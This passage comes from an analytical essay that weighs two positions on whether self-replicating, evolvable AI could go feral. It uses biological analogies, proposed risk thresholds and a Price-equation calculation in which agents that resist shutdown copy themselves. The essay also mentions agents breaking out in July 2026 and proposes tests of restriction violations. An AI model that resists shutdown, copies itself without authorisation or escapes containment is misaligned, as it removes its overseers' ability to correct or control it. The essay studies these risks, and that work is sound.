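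The two sides agree on more than they appear to in their exchange. Boudry accepts that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, considers it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, and endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution, and that evolvable AI may be only beginning. They still disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would be.

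### Analogies and evidence

Both sides rely heavily on biology. Müller and colleagues' antibiotic comparison adds little to the arithmetic of selection, which holds for anything that copies itself with variation. Tierra and Avida also provide direct evidence that simple digital programs can evolve parasitism and evasion. Müller and colleagues' claim that AI could cause a "major transition", a change on the scale of the first many-celled life, depends much more on analogy. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) observes that the trends they cite, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

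Boudry's reassurance about feral AI also rests mostly on analogy. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that decades of competition between computer viruses and their opponents have not led to catastrophe. But his paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as copying themselves without variation, so their record is weak evidence about programs that evolve. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AI to oppose feral AI. Domestic animals offer mixed support for his view. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less fit for life in the wild, but that many have gone feral anyway.

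Evidence from AI systems could narrow the disagreement. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking each deployed system for five properties: creating new instances of itself, passing on changes, generating variation, facing selection, and having access to outside tools or computers. It also proposes that developers keep records of which agent descends from which. Checking for these properties cannot settle the disagreement alone, because the Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them even though people control its reproduction. But records of descent would show which traits spread and who caused them to spread.

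An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes this measurable. If copies inherit a trait z exactly, its average changes in one generation by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_{\text{human}}, z) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_{\text{self}}, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here w_human is the number of copies of an agent that people chose to make, w_self is the number the agent made without people deciding it should, and w̄ is the average total. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half the agents resist shutdown (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). People make one copy of each resisting agent and two of each of the others, and each resisting agent also makes two copies of itself. People's choices then lower the share of resisting agents by 10 percentage points and self-copying raises it by 20, so the share grows from 50% to 60%.

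If the second term stayed clearly positive over several generations in agents outside the laboratory, it would mean that an ecosystem had formed and that Boudry's description no longer held. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, cited by a commenter on *What Does AI Want?*, showed that agents can get out, but evolution would also require lasting copies that differ and compete.

The first term tests the claim that breeding for intelligence erodes control. Researchers could run a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine for many generations, selecting only for coding ability. They would regularly measure how often the agents break their restrictions, using tests that play no part in selection. If violations rose with ability, Müller and colleagues would be right about breeding even though no agent had gone feral. If violations stayed level, that would support Boudry, who points out that chess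 programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Coding agents would be a much better test than chess programs, which can only choose moves.
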